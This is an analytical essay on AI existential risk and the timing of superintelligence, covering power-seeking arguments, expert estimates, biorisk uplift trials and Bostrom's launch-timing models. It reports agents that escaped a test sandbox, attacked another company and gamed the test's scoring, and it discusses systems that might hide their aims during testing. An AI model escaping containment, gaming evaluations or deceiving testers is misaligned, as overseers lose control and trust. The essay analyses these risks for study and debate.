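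Thorstad replies that such examples depend on simple systems or crude instructions, and that language models understand far more. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons. But a good answer in a conversation is weak evidence about what a system will do during a long task with tools and a score to maximise, because being able to explain why an action is wrong doesn't guarantee avoiding it.

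Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which an agent chooses between shutting down and entering rooms that contain various possible states. In a simplified version, the agent can shut down or enter a room where it can end up in any one of nine states. If the ten outcomes have different values, shutdown is the best outcome in only one in ten of the possible ways to assign those values. Under most assignments, then, the agent avoids shutdown because entering the room keeps more options open.

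Thorstad shows how odd this kind of counting is by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 90 states, and the agent counts a different flock of sheep in each. Dreamland then contains the best outcome in 90 of 99 cases. If the counting argument is sound, developers can make most AI systems safe by offering them Dreamland. If it is not, because a sensible agent would see that the flocks are much alike, the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown is also in doubt.

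He adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Developers train a system for particular purposes rather than picking its values at random, and the danger depends on how that training goes wrong.

Thorstad makes a good case that the theorems do not prove that AI will try to disempower humanity, but he does not show that it won't. The theorems can still give reason to guard against that outcome without proving it. If a developer releases thousands of copies of a system, only a few need to behave badly to cause harm.

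Events in 2026 provide some evidence. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, mainly to learn how the test was scored and game it. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

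These agents pursued a narrow goal far beyond what their developers had authorised, as people who fear instrumental convergence predicted. Their behaviour also weakens the reassurance Thorstad takes from GPT-4o's answer. But their goal was a better test score, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they sought power over people or tried to keep it. The incident supports the claim that capable agents may seek access they should not have, but it is little evidence that any would seek enough to disempower humanity.

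### From capability to power

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path from an AI failure to an existential outcome into steps, and argue that each needs its own evidence. The failure must affect the real world, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it, become a civilisational catastrophe, and leave people unable to recover. The July attack got as far as the first step.

If each of five steps were 80% likely, given the ones before, the chance of an existential outcome would be 33%. At 50% each, it would be 3%. Ord's 20% combines several such judgements, and modest disagreements about each can change the result by a factor of ten. A gradual loss of control need not follow these steps.

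A common objection is that AI depends on people to keep it running. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues observe that people mine the metals, build the power stations and make the chips it needs. They argue that a superintelligent system would understand this and have good reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if machines ran the whole chain from mines to data centres. Richards and colleagues expect that to take a long time, because robots improve more slowly than software, and they think people could intervene at each stage of automation.

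This is a strong argument against sudden extinction, at least for now, but a much weaker one against a permanent loss of control. Dictators also depend on farmers and electricians, but this has seldom given those workers much say in government. An AI system that controlled enough money, information or weapons could keep people working for it while robots gradually took over. The checkpoints would also be useful only if people recognised them and were still able to stop. There might also be less time than Richards and colleagues expect, since AI could speed up the design of robots.

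The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what AI can do from how widely people use it, and expect its large economic effects to take decades. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a company would not put an AI system in charge of a port or a bank until it had proved reliable at less important work, and that a system liable to cause a disaster by taking instructions too literally would fail at that earlier work.

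AI's economic effects have been slow so far, which fits this view. The view is less convincing for systems that behave well during tests and differently afterwards, as people who fear a treacherous turn expect. A company that develops AI also doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt a new model, and can give it access to the company's own computers within days. The July attack began inside a developer's test, long before slow adoption could have acted as a safeguard.

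In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues studied, LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about what AI could do at the time but disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expected new methods to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and he expected defensive AI to improve along with the attackers. Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence permanently to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of errors for a century or more. LeCun's view is more plausible if the first serious failures are survivable, while Yampolskiy's analogy is most persuasive if a single failure could be final.

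### Estimates of the whole chain

In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of published machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The average was 18%, and about a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%. The main question set no deadline, so these answers cannot be turned into a yearly risk. They are also judgements about something that has never happened, and machine learning researchers have no special training in predicting it.

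In a study that the MIT AI Risk Initiative published in June 2026, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. COVID-19 cost the United States alone about 160 times that sum. A large cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without threatening civilisation, so these figures can't be compared with Ord's.

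Several prominent researchers have given timescales for much worse outcomes. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable. The leader of a safety research team at Anthropic put the chance above 10% for the next decade. Christiano, who has doubted that there would be a single moment when things visibly go wrong, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. These researchers know the technology well, but they chose to speak out, and they have not published calculations to support their numbers.

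A 10% chance of human extinction by 2036 implies different levels of danger from AGI, depending on when one expects it to arrive. This calculation assumes, for simplicity, that only AGI could kill everyone and that it would do so as soon as it arrived or not at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give less than a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, so anyone who accepts both numbers must think that AGI would more likely than not kill everyone. Metaculus's forecast gives AGI a better than even chance of arriving by then, so the same 10% would imply a less than one in five chance that AGI kills everyone.

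## What early AI would mean for other dangers and present harms

Advanced AI could change other dangers even if no AI system turns against people. If it speeds up research enough, weapons, medicines and energy sources that might have taken a century could arrive within a decade, while parliaments, regulators and treaty negotiators work at their usual pace. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think this acceleration is more likely than not in the ten years or so after AI can do the work of human researchers, unless people agree to slow it down.

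### A century of progress in ten years

They illustrate this by compressing the history of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

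If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen faster. But people would still need time to read, argue and sleep, and legal notice periods would still apply. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings. This may help explain why it met to discuss the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speed-up to a century in which technology advances normally but everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day.

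Their forecast depends on how fast research effort grows. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year the same work needs about a tenth as much computing and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing to use. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI does as much research as people, the total would grow almost as fast as AI research effort.

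More effort does not bring proportionally more progress, since researchers duplicate each other's work and make the easier discoveries first. A standard economic model allows for both:

growth rate of technology = *α* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is a constant. *λ* is 0.75, which reflects duplication, and *β* is 2.4, which reflects how much harder discoveries become. For progress to go ten times faster, effort must first jump about 21-fold. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because researchers use up the easier discoveries ten times as fast. By the end of the decade, effort would be about 620 times today's level. In the more conservative of two scenarios, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which produces more than 300 years of progress in the model.

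The main objection is that research needs experiments as well as thought. More thinking cannot shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could run simulations, reuse old data and get more from each experiment, and that fields such as mathematics could advance quickly even while others were delayed. They also try a version of the model in which physical work and equipment account for 30% of research. Even if those did not grow at all, a ten-million-fold increase in thinking would still amount to an 80,000-fold increase in overall research effort, far more than the model requires.

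That version assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. The economist Philip Trammell suggested a less optimistic version, in which additional researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that must run one after another. The same ten-million-fold increase then makes progress only about 13 times faster, before accounting for discoveries getting harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear under this model. Their forecast therefore depends less on how much AI can think than on how far thinking can replace experiments, which nobody has measured for systems as capable as the ones they imagine.

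Uneven progress would also create a danger. If computational biology advanced quickly while clinical trials took as long as they do now, someone might design a new pathogen years before anyone had a vaccine for it.

Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, would delay benefits and defences more than weapons. A single user can cause harm with a new weapon, but protecting the public from airborne disease with germ-killing ultraviolet lamps would mean fitting them in millions of buildings.

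### What compression does to the risk

Ord's estimate of one in six for the century comes to 1.8% for an ordinary decade if the risk depends only on time. If it depends only on technical progress, a decade with a century's worth of progress carries the whole century's risk, nearly 17%. The table adds a case in which half the hazard comes from each, and a column for the 300 years of progress in the conservative scenario.

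| Source of the danger | Ordinary decade | Decade with 100 years of progress | Decade with 300 years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing of time only | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Half time, half progress | 1.8% | 9.5% | 25% |
| Progress only | 1.8% | 17% | 42% |

Some dangers, such as existing nuclear arsenals, probably depend mainly on how much time passes, while others, such as engineered pathogens, grow mainly with knowledge and equipment.

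In this example, compression brings the danger forward without making any invention more dangerous, so nearly all of it falls on people alive now instead of mostly on their descendants. Dangers that build up over time would have less time to do so. If the world needed a century's worth of inventions to become safe and got them in ten years, it would face about a 0.5% risk of full-scale nuclear war in that time, compared with Ord's estimate of 5% for a whole century.

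If technological progress became ten times faster, governments would have a tenth of the time to understand each invention, which might make it more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to be significantly higher for many years, though they do not claim that faster progress is worse overall. The long-run risk depends heavily on what happens after the first decade. If progress stayed ten times faster for a whole century, and every hundred years' worth remained as dangerous as in Ord's estimate, the risk of existential catastrophe over that century would reach 84%.

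### Biology

Researchers have tested whether AI already helps with biological weapons more directly than they have for any other danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters.

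The main question was how many people would complete the three central tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were also signs of a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without, and 69% of the AI group grew cells, compared with 55% of the others. The combined results from all the tasks suggest that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible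 range from 0.7 to 2.6 times.

A real attacker would face further obstacles, since the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require anyone to carry out the whole process. But the participants used models that are now outdated, and the trial provides little evidence of how much AI can help a trained biologist.

Newer results show a much larger effect on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, across eight sets of tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than novices using them. The Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone between 55% and 61%.

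How quickly this ability will reach the laboratory depends partly on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot might not help much until robots could do the work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes an early step towards that, in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA using instructions written by an OpenAI model. If the novices failed because the models misled them, better models could help straight away. Homeland Security News Wire reports that RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio analysed the transcripts of the 2025 trial and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with the models of 2027.

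Trials that would settle whether AI materially helps novices make dangerous viruses are only beginning. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's new model or a competitor's. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but the participants did no laboratory work and the sample was too small for a statistically significant result. The company says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

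Even a large increase in ability would not lead to attacks unless someone wanted to carry them out. David Manheim, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, points out that most people do not want to commit terrorism, and the few who do rarely have the expertise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will supply it. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that he thought a "real societal-scale bioweapon incident" was possible within a year. His view is a judgement, and Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

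Governments have begun to respond. The United States has imposed new rules on orders for synthetic DNA, and Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Both responses came within about a year and a half of the 2025 trial. That is quick for governments, but several generations of AI models can be released in that time.

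### Nuclear war

Nuclear deterrence works only if each side believes that the other could strike back after a surprise attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country with a truly effective missile defence could attack without fearing retaliation. A rival that saw this coming might strike before the defence was ready. The prospect of AI that could track submarines and mobile launchers would create a similar fear, since those are the weapons most likely to survive a first strike.

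AI could give leaders more or less time to decide how to respond to an apparent nuclear attack. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes much less. AI could leave leaders more of that time to think by checking sensor data quickly and recognising false alarms. But a government that feared a very fast attack on its command system might automate the decision to launch. That would leave no time for someone to object, as the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov did during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when he persuaded a submarine captain who wrongly believed that war had begun not to fire a nuclear torpedo.

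Compressing technological progress into fewer years would more predictably leave less time for diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for two and a half years before signing the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. If weapons technology advanced ten times faster, 25 years' worth of new weapons could appear during talks of the same length.

A short period of tension could add substantially to the risk of war. Rodriguez estimates a 0.38% chance per year of a war between the United States and Russia, which comes to 3.7% over ten years. If a race for AI tripled the yearly rate, the ten-year chance would be 10.8%.

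AI could also make a nuclear war more destructive, though probably later. MacAskill and Moorhouse think today's arsenals are unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter. But if robots built factories that built more robots, the industrial economy could grow much larger and produce many times as many warheads. A war that most countries could recover from today might then be an existential catastrophe.

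### Climate change and natural hazards

Early AI might help with slow dangers such as climate change. If most of the damage will come after 2050 and AI could deliver cheap clean energy by 2040, cutting emissions today looks less urgent. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI's benefits for the climate would far outweigh the energy it uses. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) ask what happens if AI-designed fusion power comes too late or proves insufficient. They add that fusion might solve the energy problem but not others, such as data centres' water use.

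The prospect of AGI reduces the value of cutting emissions now by the chance that AGI arrives in time multiplied by the chance that it then makes climate change easy to fix. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If AGI had a 50% chance of making climate change easy to fix, cutting emissions now would lose 10% of its value. If both chances were 80%, it would still keep 36% of its value.

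These figures overstate how much AI would help, because they leave out any damage before it arrives and treat inventing a clean power station as equivalent to replacing the world's existing ones. Carbon dioxide already in the air would stay there unless somebody removed it. Very rapid growth could also warm the planet through waste heat. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, their waste heat alone would cause around 25°C of warming.

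The argument for waiting is much stronger for natural hazards. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do not become more likely over time, and Ord puts the existential risk from all natural dangers at 0.01% per century. Waiting 20 years for better technology would therefore mean accepting a risk of about one in 50,000, rising to one in 10,000 if AI took a century to arrive. Preparing for lesser natural disasters is still worthwhile, partly because food reserves would also help after a nuclear war.

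### Present harms and future catastrophes

The possibility of early AI also affects a long-running dispute about which of AI's harms deserve attention. People often describe it as a dispute between "near-term" concerns, such as biased algorithms, and "long-term" ones, such as human extinction. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels mix up four different questions:

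- whether the harm comes from today's AI or from much more advanced systems
- whether its effects on society are immediate or far in the future
- how certain and well understood it is
- how extreme it is.

How soon a technology arrives doesn't determine how long its harm lasts. A court might use a simple risk-scoring program today when it sends someone to prison for 20 years, so the effect of this near-term technology could last into the 2040s. If AGI arrived in 2033 and caused a catastrophe the next year, that "long-term" danger would happen before the prison sentence ended. Once both kinds of harm could happen within years, people who focus on present harms and people who focus on catastrophe differ mainly over certainty and scale. A biased program has identifiable victims now, whereas an AI takeover may never happen but could kill or disempower everyone.

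The labels have also obscured what people disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni objected to Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over whether work on the danger was already important and likely to help. They also worried that framing the issue as a choice between the present and the distant future would lead researchers to neglect AI's effects over the next five to ten years. Many forecasts now place AGI within or just beyond that period.

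Some present harms could make a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI may worsen other existential risks. Loi and colleagues describe a possible sequence in which human rights violations weaken democracy, and countries become less able to cooperate, then fail to deal with a threat to everyone. This sequence is plausible, and it gives people worried about extinction a reason to care about courts and elections. But neither work estimates how likely it is, so neither can show how to divide a budget between present harms and later catastrophes.

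Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously but object to the attention that AGI and longtermism receive. They say that people who treat AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. They also argue that multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous number of future lives gives a false impression of precision and lets extinction outweigh any violation of the rights of people alive today. They would rather investigate concrete harms, assess AI systems for their effects on fundamental rights, and build institutions that can hold companies to account.

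Their criticism applies to Bostrom's calculation, and the wide differences between estimates of AI risk support their complaint about precision. It is less effective against Shulman and Thornley's case, which counts only people now alive. Warning about AGI also does not require treating it as inevitable, since many people warn about it because they hope to prevent or delay it.

Loi and colleagues also suspect that companies like talk of extinction because it does not threaten their profits. That may be true of vague warnings about a distant danger, but a pause in training the most advanced systems would cost the companies a lot of money.

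### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

*Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests whether such talk makes the public less worried about those present risks. The researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that saw none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

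Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not lower their belief that AI could cause immediate harms, and in the first experiment that belief rose by 0.18 points.

The second experiment gave some support to the distraction theory. People who had read headlines about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this difference. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones over the next ten years, so the headlines did not reverse their priorities.

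These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which reading about extinction makes people forget about bias or job losses. But they measured reactions to only a few headlines, and years of such coverage might have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also do not show how extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A foundation has a limited budget, so spending more on extinction risk could leave less for present harms even if people worry about both.

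Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. This shows that catastrophic risks attract a lot of money, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. Without the longtermist argument, some of those donors might have funded malaria nets or pandemic research.

Campaigners worried about catastrophe may need to talk about present harms to gain support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaign about those threats might win stricter rules for chatbots and hiring software, but the rules would protect people from a dangerous new model only if they also covered what companies do before releasing it.

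## When to act and how long to wait

Delaying the launch of a superintelligence would give researchers more time to make it safe. It would also prolong every danger that a safe superintelligence could remove, from nuclear war to heart disease. The best delay depends on how quickly the launch becomes safer and on what people lose in the meantime. Bostrom has reached very different answers depending on which people he counts.

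### From ten million years to a few months

Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than about settling space quickly. He estimated that the stars of our galactic neighbourhood could support 10²³ people at a time, so every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1% of the time available. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

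He already made an exception for people who hold a person-affecting view. They care whether anyone now alive will survive to enjoy the benefits, so they have to weigh the risk that a catastrophe kills people now alive against the risk that those people die of old age first.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turns this exception into a set of models. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. In the simplest model, people now alive have 40 more years to live on average. A safe superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

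(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The threshold depends on how much life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the launch would raise life expectancy only at a risk below 33%.

This model compares launching now with never launching, but people could also launch later, when the risk is lower. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall at a steady rate *r* from its starting level *p*₀. With a yearly chance of dying of *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, the best time to wait is

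*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here *m*₀ is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. The table shows other results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, all with the risk falling by a tenth each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

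| What the model includes | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after the launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Aversion to gambling with one's life | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

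Discounting at 3% a year lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44% for someone who has to choose between launching now and never launching. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much.

The best wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate speed, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon removes most of the risk. With a starting risk of 20% and no discounting, the best wait is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 2.6 years if it falls by half each year, and under ten months if it falls by 99% a year.

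### Whose deaths count

A simpler rule, which Bostrom attributes to Binder (2021), makes it easier to see why the 2003 and 2026 papers disagree. Binder weighed the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the risks that build up before launch. Under the rule, the best time to launch is when the proportional gain from another year of safety work has fallen to the level of the background hazard.

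Suppose the launch risk *p* starts at 20% and falls continuously at a rate *r* of 10% a year. Ignore the value of the years before the launch, so that only a safe launch counts. If the background hazard is *h*, the chance of getting that far and launching safely is *e*^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*), and it is highest when

*rp* / (1 − *p*) = *h*

At the start, a year's work raises the chance of a safe launch by about two percentage points, from 80% to 82%, which is a proportional gain of 2.5%.

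If only humanity's survival counts, *h* is the yearly risk that something else destroys it. Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 0.08% a year from dangers other than AI, so take 0.1%. The best wait is then 30 years, by which time the launch risk has fallen to 1%. If *h* is Bostrom's 2.5% chance that a living person dies each year, the gain from waiting only just matches the loss at the start, so it is best to launch at once. (His own formula gives eight months, partly because it also counts the years of life before the launch and partly because a fall of a tenth each year is slightly faster than a continuous rate of 10%.)

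But 2.5% a year is much higher than the actual death rate. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. His model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are young enough that they will probably die decades from now. The model therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. The table shows how much this matters.

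| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Existential hazard of 0.1% | Today's death rate, 0.8% | Bostrom's 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79 years | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | 30 years | 10 years | Launch now |
| 50% | 9 years | 5 years | 3 years |

The ten-year wait in the middle column is slightly too long, because a fixed group of people dies at a faster rate as it ages. Even so, someone who cares only about people alive today could reasonably wait most of a decade if the starting risk is 20%.

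These people would not all want to wait equally long. A healthy 20-year-old loses little by waiting ten years. Someone with a 20% chance of dying each year would, by the same rule, accept any launch risk below 67%. Bostrom expects people who are old, ill or poor to prefer an earlier launch, and he argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward. He rejects one argument for a later launch, which is that a life is more or less complete at about 70, so young people have the most to lose from an early launch and old people have little to gain. He rejects it partly because it seems to confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it.

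The rule also means that a one-off safety breakthrough would bring the launch forward without making it safer. If a discovery halved the launch risk overnight, from 20% to 10%, people following the rule for humanity's survival would launch seven years earlier, still at a 1% risk. They would launch at a lower risk only if a discovery made safety research faster from then on.

### Wealth against survival

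In a 2024 model, as Bostrom describes it, Jones considers how long to run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction. This is a state risk, because the danger lasts as long as the AI runs, whereas the launch of AI in Bostrom's model is a transition risk.

In a simple model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people can switch it off at any time and keep the wealth. Because the growth rate is ten times the risk, they should stop once a year of life is worth more to them than ten times what they consume in it. If a year of life is worth six times their consumption at the start, they should run the AI at first.

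The answer then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which is measured by the elasticity *η* in Ramsey's formula for the discount rate. If *η* is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times as rich if they survived but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *η* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken about a 4% risk of extinction. Both values are common in economics, so reasonable people could disagree by decades about when to stop.

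The prospect of a longer life makes people willing to take much larger risks. If the AI also doubled everyone's remaining years, a person who cared only about life expectancy would accept any risk below 50%, however little they valued extra money. This calculation counts each extra year of life as much as the last, whereas each extra pound matters less as a person gets richer. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on the hope that AI would greatly slow ageing.

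### A pause just before deployment

Bostrom advises developers to reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. In most of his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, then 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that.

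If the launch risk is 20% when AGI first exists, at these rates it falls to about 14% after the first burst of work and 10.5% after 1.3 years. Before AGI, when the risk falls by 5% to 10% a year, 1.3 years of research would lower it only to between 17% and 19%. If AGI is five years away and the risk is 20% today, the best policy in Bostrom's model is to pause for about nine months once AGI arrives. If developers could also reach AGI sooner, the best policy would be to do so at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have.

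The burst of safety progress is an assumption, since nobody has yet had an AGI to study. Researchers might make great progress once they have a real system, or they might find that it can deceive them. The pause would also come when the developer had the most to lose by waiting. Bostrom notes that any lead the front-runner has now is a few months, so a company that paused alone for 1.3 years would probably fall behind.

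Developers could use test results to decide when to launch, instead of pausing for a fixed time. In one of Bostrom's models, the launch risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average is 50%. A system's chance of failing each test equals its launch risk. A single pass lowers the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, because the most dangerous systems would seldom pass. Developers then launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working if it keeps failing.

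Bostrom's rule assumes that a dangerous system is more likely to fail tests than a safe one. Olle Häggström, replying to another author, warns that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its aims and abilities. If such a system passed every test, developers following the rule would become more confident for no good reason.

Conditions around the time of AGI could also change the best length of pause. If AI systems a little short of AGI made war or bioterrorism more likely, waiting would lead to more deaths. An effective treatment for ageing would have the opposite effect. Bostrom gives an example in which the rate of age-related decline falls by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for a much safer launch and lose no more than they would in ten years without the treatment. He does not estimate how likely such a treatment is, but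 someone who thinks medicine could achieve it without superintelligence has good reason to favour a longer pause than his main results suggest.

### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström first objects to whom Bostrom counts. Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, but his 2026 models leave out everyone not yet born. Bostrom makes this limit clear and says that his paper supports no particular policy. Häggström thinks that isn't enough, because policymakers may act on the conclusion and ignore the qualifications.

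He also argues that the models measure well-being and leave out most of what people want. He expects that few people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, because many care about later generations or simply do not want the world to end. Jan Kulveit, one of several critics who replied on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, added that some people want to live in a world they can understand. He said that in Bostrom's analogy, a planner decides on the operation without asking the patient.

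Bostrom replied that he was analysing the trade-offs, not deciding who should make the choice. He would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but he thinks it is worth working out separately because it may be part of a more plausible view. He suggested that AI could help people understand the world, which already contains many devices and institutions that most of us cannot explain.

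Another critic argued that the same reasoning might have led people in any earlier century to gamble humanity's future on a slim chance of living much longer. If they had done so repeatedly, we would probably not be here. The critic also thought that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Bostrom answered that governments still come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. For example, they spend far more on public amenities today than on nuclear waste, and they leave large debts to their successors.

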